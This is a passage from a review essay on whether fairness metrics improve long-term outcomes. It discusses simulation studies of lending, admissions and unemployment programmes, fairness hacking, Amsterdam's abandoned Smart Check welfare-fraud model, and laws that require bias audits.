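A policy that seems to work against a goal in one round can advance it in later ones. *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (Heidari and Kleinberg, 2021) models a society that has a limited number of places in something like higher education and wants as many people as possible to succeed in them. A person's chance of success depends on their ability and is higher if they come from an advantaged family. A disadvantaged person who succeeds becomes advantaged, and so do their children.

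Suppose a person's chance of success is 0.6 times their ability, plus 0.2 if they are advantaged. A disadvantaged applicant with an ability of 0.7 has a 42% chance, and an advantaged applicant with an ability of 0.4 has a 44% chance. A society that considers only this generation would pick the advantaged applicant. But if the disadvantaged applicant succeeds, their child will also get the 0.2 boost. If the child is certain to get a place and the society gives the next generation half weight, the child's boost adds 0.42 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.042 to the value of picking the disadvantaged applicant. That choice is then worth 0.462, while picking the advantaged applicant is still worth 0.44.

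Heidari and Kleinberg conclude that even a society with no interest in equality can have reason to favour disadvantaged applicants who are slightly less likely to succeed. Depending on the numbers, it should do this either in every generation or only until the disadvantaged group has shrunk to a certain size. The permanent policy is more likely to be best when places are plentiful, the advantage of family background is small and the society cares a lot about the future.

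The model includes only one kind of opportunity, and its parameters stay the same for every generation. It covers social class but not discrimination by race or sex. Anyone using the result to set an admissions policy would first have to estimate how much one person's success helps their children.

### Long-term unemployment in Switzerland

Public employment services in several countries use algorithms to predict which newly unemployed people will still be out of work much later. The Flemish service contacts people at the highest risk first. Austria's service planned to focus its support on people with middling prospects, on the grounds that training makes little difference to people whose prospects are very good or very bad.

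In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) simulated both approaches. They used Swiss records from 2003 on about 100,000 unemployed people aged 24 to 55, some of whom had taken part in one of six employment programmes. Long-term unemployment affected 43.6% of the women and 39.7% of the men, a gap of 3.9 percentage points. Zezulka and Genin argue for "prospective fairness", comparing inequality before an algorithm is used with the inequality likely to follow.

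In the simulations, requiring the risk predictions to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity made the programmes less well targeted, so they did less to reduce long-term unemployment overall and to close the gap between women and men. This is probably because more women really were at risk, and requiring the predictions to flag women and men at the same rate hides some of that difference.

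The Austrian approach was no more efficient than helping the people at highest risk. The best results came from predicting how much each person would benefit from each programme. A course greatly helps someone whose risk it would cut from 50% to 30%, but doesn't help someone whose risk would stay at 80%. Earlier research had found that programme assignments in Switzerland, Belgium and Germany were no better than random, which left much room for improvement.

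This is stronger evidence than the lending model offers, because it uses records of what happened to people in real programmes. But it is still a simulation based on the labour market of 2003, and nobody has tested the policies on new job seekers.

Zezulka and Genin also discuss a 2022 result by Alan Mishler and Niccolò Dalmasso that a predictor satisfying equalised odds, or a condition close to calibration within groups, on past data will violate that condition once people act on the predictions. Suppose 60% of both men and women with a certain score would stay unemployed, but a course they all take cuts this to 50% for men and 40% for women. The same score now corresponds to different risks for men and women, although the only change is that the course reduced unemployment. An auditor who looked only at the metric might mistake this improvement for a new unfairness.

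### Equal approvals and unequal wealth in Eutopia

In the lending model, metrics do harm by causing too many loans. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem, in which a lender treats applicants equally but people in one group stop applying. Its artificial population of 12,000 men and 12,000 women is based on a public income dataset, and the men start out wealthier. In the simulation, repaying a loan makes a borrower richer, being approved encourages a group to apply again, and wealthier groups apply more often.

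The lender is a computer program that learns to maximise profit and is penalised for breaking a fairness condition. The penalty grows while the lender breaks the condition and shrinks once it complies. Palit and colleagues compared a condition on decisions, which limited the gap in true positive rates, with a condition on outcomes, which limited the gap in average wealth. The table gives the averages from ten runs.

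| Lender's aim | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's gain in wealth ÷ women's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Profit with similar true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Profit with similar average wealth | 4.91 | 46.5 | 1.05 |

The lender soon equalised its true positive rates. The penalty then faded, and the lender behaved almost as if it were pursuing only profit. Men applied four times as often as women and got four times as many loans per person, so their wealth kept growing faster. By the end, 1.8% of women were getting a loan in each training period. The condition on wealth kept affecting the lender's choices because the wealth gap would have reopened without it. The condition cut the final gap by 96% compared with pursuing profit alone, and cost the lender about a third of its profit.

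Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term fairness requires measuring outcomes instead of decisions, but their results show that measuring outcomes is not enough. They also tested two conditions that told the lender to raise either the average wealth of the poorer group or the sum of the two groups' averages. These left wealth gaps of about 3,080 and 1,960, both larger than when the lender pursued only profit, because women's wealth had grown seven to ten times as fast as men's. The learning method also mattered. With a standard method that did not account for how people would react to its decisions, even the condition on the wealth gap left an average gap of 745, and results varied widely between runs.

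The simulation also assumes that defaulting does not hurt borrowers. Eutopia therefore leaves out the source of harm in Liu and colleagues' model, and cannot show whether the extra loans that closed the wealth gap would have left some people worse off. It also keeps each person's chance of defaulting fixed, however rich they become.

### How the cost of fairness changes

Eutopia's lender gave up a third of its profit for a smaller wealth gap, but other models suggest that fairness can become cheaper over time. Jabbari and Wang (2026) use a lending model much like Liu and colleagues' in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*. They count a policy as fair if it keeps the groups' average scores close together, and define the price of fairness as the share of maximum profit the lender gives up. In a single round, that price can approach 100%, even when the groups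 start with nearly identical scores.

Over many rounds, the lender can do much better by treating some loans as investments. In the earlier example, it loses half a unit on average by lending to someone with a 70% chance of repaying, but the borrower's score tends to rise. If the score keeps rising, the borrower becomes profitable. Jabbari and Wang prove that simple policies of this kind can close the gap between groups at a low cost. But the model has only one lender. A real bank might take the losses on early loans and then lose its improved customers to a competitor.

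Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, found that a fairer policy can sometimes benefit the lender too. In their model, the lender chooses how much weight, from 0 to 1, to give fairness, defined as reducing the rejection rate of the group with the highest rate. They tested this on the same 2003 credit data, again with a gain of 75 points for repaying and a loss of 150 for defaulting. For every weight below about 0.19, some fairer policy would have left the lender or the worse-off group better off once borrowers' scores had changed, without harming the other. At a weight of about 0.19, the minimum score for black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the minimum for white applicants stayed the same.

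The result depended on how fairness was defined. When the aim was to shrink the difference between the groups' rejection rates, the lender could also do this by refusing more white applicants, and it did best by ignoring fairness.

Valdrighi and colleagues also warn about lenders that judge themselves by accuracy. In one test, scores could fall after a default but never rise. Lending to more black applicants lowered their average chance of repaying, but it made the lender's later decisions more accurate because the lender could correctly refuse those who had defaulted. A bank that monitored only accuracy and rejection rates would have considered the policy a success.

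### Gaps between identical groups

*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) starts with two identical groups. The models above all start with unequal groups, which might suggest that a metric only has to hold until the original gap is gone. In the paper's model, a college admits the best-qualified people, and its choices satisfy equalised odds in every generation. Those it admits are more likely to be well qualified in the next generation.

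Gaps still appear by chance, fade and reappear. They are largest when the groups are small and places are scarce, and tiny in large populations. With ten people in each group and places for a tenth of the population, nearly all the well-qualified people can at some point belong to one group.

Pokharel and colleagues then made members of the leading group who didn't get into college slightly more likely to succeed anyway, as might happen if they knew more successful people. An increase of three percentage points was enough to make permanent a gap that had arisen by chance. If the college has places for 30% of the population and 90% of those admitted succeed, an increase of 15 points eventually shuts the other group out completely, even though the college never breaks equalised odds. The college would have to look beyond its own admissions to find the cause.

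### What the models can settle

These models are useful for refuting general claims. A single realistic counterexample is enough to show that satisfying a metric doesn't guarantee a better outcome, and Liu and colleagues described one. The models also help a decision maker work out what to measure. For example, a bank considering demographic parity needs to know how likely its extra borrowers are to repay and how much a default would hurt them.

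The models are much weaker as forecasts, because their conclusions can depend on a single assumed number. In the example where Group A is nine times as large, demographic parity lowers Group B's average score by 12 points, assuming a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points. If a default lowers it by 75 points instead, the same loans raise the group's average by 12 points.

Assumptions about people who are refused matter just as much. In Liu and colleagues' model, refusal leaves a person's score unchanged, so a loan helps on average only if the chance of repaying is above two thirds. Valdrighi and colleagues assume in their main experiments that a refusal lowers the score by 50 points, which makes a loan better than a refusal for anyone with more than about a 44% chance of repaying. Judging which assumption is closer to the truth would require data on what happens to refused applicants.

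Longer forecasts are even harder. Liu and colleagues modelled only one round of lending because, over longer periods, changes in the wider economy might outweigh the effects of the bank's policy. Eutopia covers thousands of rounds, but nobody has compared its predictions with the history of a real group of borrowers.

Which outcome to model is an ethical choice, so better data would not settle it. A credit score estimates a borrower's risk to lenders and measures the borrower's welfare only indirectly. Someone who repays an expensive loan by going without heating may gain points while becoming poorer. Wealth is closer to what most people care about, but it leaves out security and health. Measuring the goal therefore raises the same problem of construct validity as measuring the decision.

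Averages also don't show how gains and losses are spread. Lending to the top 40 applicants in Group B gives the group its best average score, but about eight of those borrowers will default and lose 150 points each. A bank whose goal was to protect the most vulnerable applicants might reject that policy.

Long-term goals can conflict, just as metrics do. Schwöbel and Remmers describe a 2019 study by Sampath Kannan, Aaron Roth and Juba Ziani of how college admissions affect later hiring. One possible goal is that equally suitable people from every group have the same chance of eventually getting a job. Another is that employers who look at graduates' grades have no reason to also consider their group. In general, a college cannot achieve both. Likewise, Heidari and Kleinberg's model can calculate the best policy for a society that gives the next generation half weight, but it cannot determine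 whether that weight is right.

### Who has the data and the time

Schwöbel and Remmers acknowledge that people might already be much better at designing fair policies if they knew how a loan or a college place affected someone's later life. Machine learning researchers seldom have datasets that follow the same people for years. Organisations could build them, but collecting that much information about individuals raises concerns about privacy and surveillance.

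A bank has no repayment records for the applicants it refused, including those it would approve under a fairness metric. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this problem. The bank could learn about these applicants by lending to a few people just below its usual cut-off and tracking what happens. Larger experiments are harder to justify. Palit and colleagues point out that measuring long-term harm would mean using lending rules that researchers expect to fail, which would be unethical and could break fair-lending laws. A bank may also have little reason to wait for results if its managers must meet annual profit targets.

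A public employment service is in a much better position than a private lender. It can record who was offered a programme, who took part and who found work, even among people it decided not to help. Reducing long-term unemployment is already part of its job, and it benefits from later improvements that a lender might lose to a competitor. It could introduce a new targeting rule in a few offices, compare them with the others after a year or two, and replace the model's assumptions with what it observed.

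## What happens when people are asked to state and use fairness goals

A public employment service may have the records to test its policies, but its staff still have to agree on what the policies are for. Evidence on how people do this comes from fieldwork, surveys, small workshops and one unusually well-documented city project.

### Choices made without a stated goal

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. A client wanted the team to identify promising customers among people who needed special financing to buy a car because of poor credit histories. The team couldn't measure "promising" directly, so it considered several substitutes and ended up trying to predict credit scores. Different substitutes would have favoured different customers, but the team chose between them mainly by what data it had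 and what the client would accept, and rarely discussed the ethics of the choice. This was only one team, but the case shows that people can settle an ethically important question before anyone mentions a fairness metric.

Many organisations have published toolkits to help such teams. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) analysed 27 of them, chosen for variety from 57 found in 2021. The toolkits often described fairness as a social problem that requires many kinds of people to take part, but most of their practical help consisted of technical steps for individual engineers. Few explained how to involve people without technical training, or what an engineer should do if a manager doesn't want to hear about a problem. The study examined the toolkits' contents, so it doesn't show how teams use them, and newer toolkits may be better.

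A team with no stated goal can also choose its metric after seeing the results. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways to hide unfairness by choosing after the fact what to measure, one of which is to keep the same metric but change which groups to compare. This resembles p-hacking in science, where a researcher runs many tests and reports only the ones that worked. Suppose an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons between groups that a system treats alike, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A critic could publish only the false alarm, and a vendor with a real problem could leave out the comparison that reveals it.

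In the second kind of hacking, someone keeps the groups but changes the metric. The employer in the hiring example could truthfully announce that it satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity without mentioning that it hired 50% of Group A and 20% of Group B. *Fairness Hacking* demonstrates both kinds on real datasets, which shows that they are possible but not that they are common.

Honest technical decisions can change the numbers just as much. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning* describes a team in Amsterdam that suspected its way of dividing data into training and test sets was distorting its bias analysis. When the team shuffled old and new cases together before dividing them, the measured gap in false positive rates fell from 0.40 to 0.16. The team had a good reason for the change and checked that the model performed equally well under both methods,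 but someone who saw only the final figure could not distinguish this correction from hacking. Announcing a goal in advance would not have helped much, because the choice concerned the test data.

### Guidance and tools for stating goals

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, recommends that public bodies write a "fairness position statement". Its 2019 guide, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, tells teams to explain their fairness criteria in plain language and publish the explanation for the people affected. The institute's workbook for civil servants, *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), keeps the statement and adds group exercises, including one on choosing definitions of fairness for particular uses.

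This is close to what Schwöbel and Remmers want, but the timing differs. Under the 2019 guide, a team writes its statement after considering the formal metrics and building one into the system. Critics can then challenge the statement, but a team can still choose the metric first and find reasons for it later.

Users state their values more directly in FairnessLab, the web tool based on the four-choice framework and its extension to the decision maker's own interests. Hertweck and colleagues want both decision makers and the people affected to answer the framework's questions, and the answers then determine a formula. But the paper leaves the definition of benefit to "hypothetical stakeholders". It shows that answers can be turned into a metric; it doesn't show that a bank and its rejected applicants could agree on the answers, which is harder.

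### Nine employees at Kiva

In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to staff at Kiva, an American charity whose website lets people lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers around the world. Kiva's software recommends loans to lenders, so it influences which borrowers get funded. Between December 2024 and June 2025, nine employees from five departments took part in three workshops, each with two one-hour sessions. They discussed how to make search results and personalised emails fair, picked the three factors they considered most important, and talked about how Kiva would know whether it had succeeded.

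Many of their concerns had little to do with how loans were distributed. One employee thought a clear photograph of a smiling face probably attracts lenders, which is unfair to borrowers without one. Others worried about how to explain a borrower's circumstances without reducing a person to statistics or overwhelming the reader. They also disagreed about how far Kiva should steer its lenders. One suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as some farmers' markets rotate stalls. Another was wary of "playing God" by telling lenders which loans were fair.

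Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues sorted these concerns using a theory from workplace research that distinguishes fair outcomes, fair procedures, and respectful treatment. They then assembled indicators for all three, including the emotion that photographs convey, the share of users who rely on recommendations, and people's views on whether the site is fair.

The employees' choices were narrower. When asked in the workshops for three key indicators, they most often chose lender conversion (how many lenders become regular users) and the funding rates of loans that were about to expire or nearly complete. These look more like ordinary business measures than measures of dignity or fair procedure. Some employees defended conversion by arguing that lenders who keep coming back will fund more borrowers. That is reasonable, but the number of borrowers funded could rise while the same ones kept being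 overlooked. The employees could easily state broader goals but struggled to say how anyone would measure them, and nobody could predict how improving one indicator would affect the others.

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues hope the indicators will serve as "boundary objects", meaning things that different groups can use for their own purposes and still recognise as the same thing. Someone who works with borrowers and someone who works with lenders might look at the same figures about photographs and raise different problems. This is a modest version of the claim that metrics can mediate between technical and ethical debate. So far it is a plan, because the dashboard was still future work when the paper appeared, and no borrowers or lenders attended the workshops.

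### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to apply a stated fairness goal to decisions about real welfare applicants. When someone applies, a caseworker reviews the application and can refer it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening.

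The city had reason to be careful because a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, later examined Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The investigation produced a technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports), and a main article, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

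The city wrote down that it wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. It estimated that the model could save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations.

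#### Which wrongful flags to count

Officials decided that wrongful investigations should fall equally on different groups. They measured this with the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model show how much this choice of metric mattered.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
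|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure, which is equivalent to predictive parity, but harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city thought the last measure was mostly about efficiency, so it rejected that measure. It chose the false positive share after considering how much harm a needless investigation does.

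That reason doesn't fully support that metric. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the city had met its target by cutting the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged (13.7 divided by 40.3), compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position. The false positive share was the right measure if the goal was to spread the burden evenly between communities, but the city needed the false positive rate if it wanted to protect people who needed no investigation equally, whatever their nationality.

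Another Amsterdam team, working on a model that selected addresses for investigation, did choose the false positive rate. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the team started from "proportionality", the principle that the city should burden citizens with investigations only when necessary. It then followed a University of Chicago decision tree, which includes questions such as whether an intervention is punitive. The two teams started with much the same worry but chose different formulas, so the goal of avoiding needless investigations was not specific enough to determine which formula to use.

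#### Removing one bias

The city tested its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers for errors, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite pattern, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

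To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, they gave non-Western cases less weight and Western cases more, and they did the reverse among people whose applications had been fine. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion, and the gap in false positive shares nearly closed. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

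Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. This goes further than the impossibility theorems, which only rule out closing every gap at once. A bad enough model can improve on several measures together. The conflict was predictable in this case, though, because flags on non-Dutch applicants were already correct more often than flags on Dutch applicants, and demanding stronger evidence before flagging non-Dutch applicants would tend to widen that difference.

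#### Who objected

The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, heard about the plan in late 2021. After three meetings, it asked the city to stop. It objected to treating age and similar facts as signs of risk, and thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the model.

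Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also wanted the project to end. He warned that equalising results by nationality might leave some groups, such as migrant women, worse off, and that the city would struggle to find every such group. His deeper objection was to judging people by data about others' past behaviour. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

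Most of this criticism concerned the goal, so a better formula would not have answered it. The city had invited comment on how to build a fair screening model, but its critics questioned whether to build one at all. The elected city council had little say either. Its members learned of the project in the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Council member Elisabeth IJmker later said that the many protocols had obscured political questions such as "What is bias?"

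#### The pilot and its end

The model screened nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The pilot mainly tested whether the model was free of bias and whether it found problem applications better than caseworkers did. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model failed both tests. It flagged more people than the old process had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city had set the threshold too low, which would explain the extra flags but not why the bias changed direction.

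The city's account, which Openresearch.amsterdam published in July 2024, is more favourable. The city states that the model appeared to outperform the old method, that false positives fell and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts contradict each other on performance, but on bias they may be describing the same data. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher among women would be 12.2%, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would arise by chance only about one time in thirty.

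In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, which it had set as a condition. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have liked about 12 more months of testing. The city council agreed to end the project the following April, although Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates its end to that autumn. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

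Stating a goal and a metric helped Amsterdam's officials because it gave them a test that their model could fail, and they acted on the result. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. But Amsterdam had not said how large a gap it would accept, and a pilot of 1,600 cases could not have provided certainty. The city also did not hold its caseworkers to the same standard. After the pilot, it returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision".

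Written claims can also remain in place after the evidence no longer supports them. Smart Check is listed as "out of use" in its *Researchworthiness* entry on the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government website that informs the public about such systems. Yet the version of the entry last changed in September 2025 still lists among the model's advantages that it treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do.

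### Whether lay people understand the metrics

The Participation Council could discuss the purpose of Smart Check without much mathematics, but people need to understand the options if they are to help choose a formula. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested how well non-experts understand such options in two online surveys with about 500 participants in total. They described demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds as everyday rules, then asked people to apply them to specific cases. Participants with more education understood the rules better, and one version of equal opportunity was especially hard to understand.

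People who understood a rule poorly were also less likely to object to it. Public approval of a metric may therefore partly reflect misunderstanding, which is a problem for surveys that ask people which metric they prefer. In one such study, *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2019), Saxena, Huang and colleagues asked people how to divide loan money between two applicants with different repayment rates. The most popular answer was to divide it in proportion to those rates. This kind of question is easy to understand because it describes an outcome, but it reveals less about which error rates people would want a bank to equalise across thousands of applicants.

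Discussion can produce agreement on a fairness metric. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) explained several metrics to 18 people with no AI expertise, using credit ratings as the example. Participants first gave their personal preferences in individual sessions, then negotiated a shared choice in teams. The teams agreed, so at least some participants accepted a metric other than their first preference. It is harder to tell whether they had learned something or merely compromised. The result also had no practical consequences, and a bank's managers and its rejected applicants would have much more to disagree about.

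People may also care about the discussion itself. In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (Lee and Baykal, 2017), participants divided tasks or goods both by talking and with an algorithm designed to be fair, and they tended to consider the algorithm's divisions less fair. A metric that compared only who got what would not capture this reaction, much as standard metrics would not capture the Kiva employees' concerns about respect.

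### Better numbers on the dashboard

Amsterdam could retrain its model because the city had built it. Many public bodies buy their systems and can change only what happens to the scores afterwards. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what such adjustments achieve in early warning systems, which colleges use to identify students at risk of dropping out. Advisers offer help to the students these systems flag.

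McConvey and colleagues used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They applied six published methods for making predictions fairer to a research model, under the restrictions a vendor's contract would typically impose. They checked demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, and tracked which groups each kind of error affected. If the model predicts that a struggling student will succeed, that student never appears on an adviser's list. Wrongly predicting that a successful student will fail takes up an appointment and may make the student feel singled out.

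The methods moved these errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities, and still served small, marginalised groups badly. McConvey and colleagues call the result "fairness theatre", in which the metrics on a college's dashboard converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. They don't mean that anyone intends to deceive.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model treats finishing the course as the positive outcome. Equal opportunity then compares only students who will finish, and is met when the same share of them in each group avoids a needless flag. A college could meet that condition while the model still missed 20% of struggling students in one group and 50% in another. Equalised odds would reveal this difference. A college whose stated goal was to reach every struggling student would have a reason to look at those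 students first.

Two of the six methods directed their corrections towards groups that were already better off. McConvey and colleagues attribute this to their own implementation, which used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. The result therefore doesn't show that the methods must fail, but a college could easily make the same mistake. Stating in advance which students the adjustment was supposed to help, and why, would have made the mistake easier to notice. It would not have given access to the vendor's model, though, and the vendor had decided which facts to use and what outcome to predict.

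The study covers one college and simulates the restrictions instead of observing a real contract. It also measures prediction errors, not whether advisers' help kept anyone in college. Other research has found little evidence that the help these systems trigger reduces dropout.

### Laws that require a test but not a goal

Some laws require organisations to look for bias but not to say what fairness means in their case. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. In the hiring example, the result for Group B is 20% ÷ 50% = 0.4.

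The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply with the audit law. It might then face a discrimination claim. A separate American guideline, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination that the employer may have to justify. In effect, the audit law makes every employer measure a version of demographic parity, whatever the employer is trying to achieve.

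Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, collect evidence that this has not worked well. One study found that only about 5% of employers had posted an audit. Its researchers called this "null compliance" because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. A review of 116 audits found missing demographic data and unclear methods. Some audits described the makeup of the candidates who got through but didn't examine whether the tool had screened out qualified people. The law also places its duties on employers, while vendors can cite trade secrets to refuse an audit.

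Colorado and the European Union took broader approaches. Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2024, gave duties to developers and users of high-risk systems. Users had to assess a system's effects and report discrimination to the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering it. Legislators later postponed the Act's start to June 2026. The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, classes recruitment tools as high-risk. Providers of these tools must use representative data and manage risks, while employers must monitor results and tell applicants about the system. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. Neither law, as adopted, prescribed a fairness metric. Organisations can therefore choose a metric that fits the context, but this freedom also allows fairness hacking unless they have to explain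 their choice.

A system that passes a fairness metric may still break discrimination law. PrivacyWeb's *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026) summarises research by Eindhoven University of Technology for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The researchers found similarities between fairness methods and the frameworks for assessing discrimination claims. These similarities can help an organisation that wants an early warning, but a court also has to consider things that fairness ratios don't measure, such as whether an employer had a good reason for a requirement.

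### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies compares similar projects with and without a stated goal, so none can show that stating one leads to better decisions. A supporter of stated goals can point out that Amsterdam caught its own mistake. A sceptic can reply that four years of careful work on goals and metrics produced no usable system, and that the Participation Council had asked the city to stop long before the pilot.

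Comparing existing projects would not settle the matter, because organisations that write down their goals probably differ in other ways. Amsterdam had money, outside advisers and a recent national scandal to learn from. It also handed over its documents immediately, while it was confident that the model was fair, whereas Lighthouse Reports had spent more than a year fighting for similar material elsewhere. Well-documented cases may therefore come disproportionately from organisations that were already trying hard.

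An experiment would be more informative, and the first stage need not be expensive. Researchers could give several dozen teams the same lending or hiring problem and ask a random half to write down a goal before seeing any results. They could compare which metrics the two groups chose, how often teams changed metrics after seeing the results, and whether outsiders could spot a mismatch between a team's reasons and its formula. Learning whether applicants ended up better off would take longer. A public body with many local offices could ask some offices to state goals before adopting a new system, then follow applicants at all the offices for a year or two.
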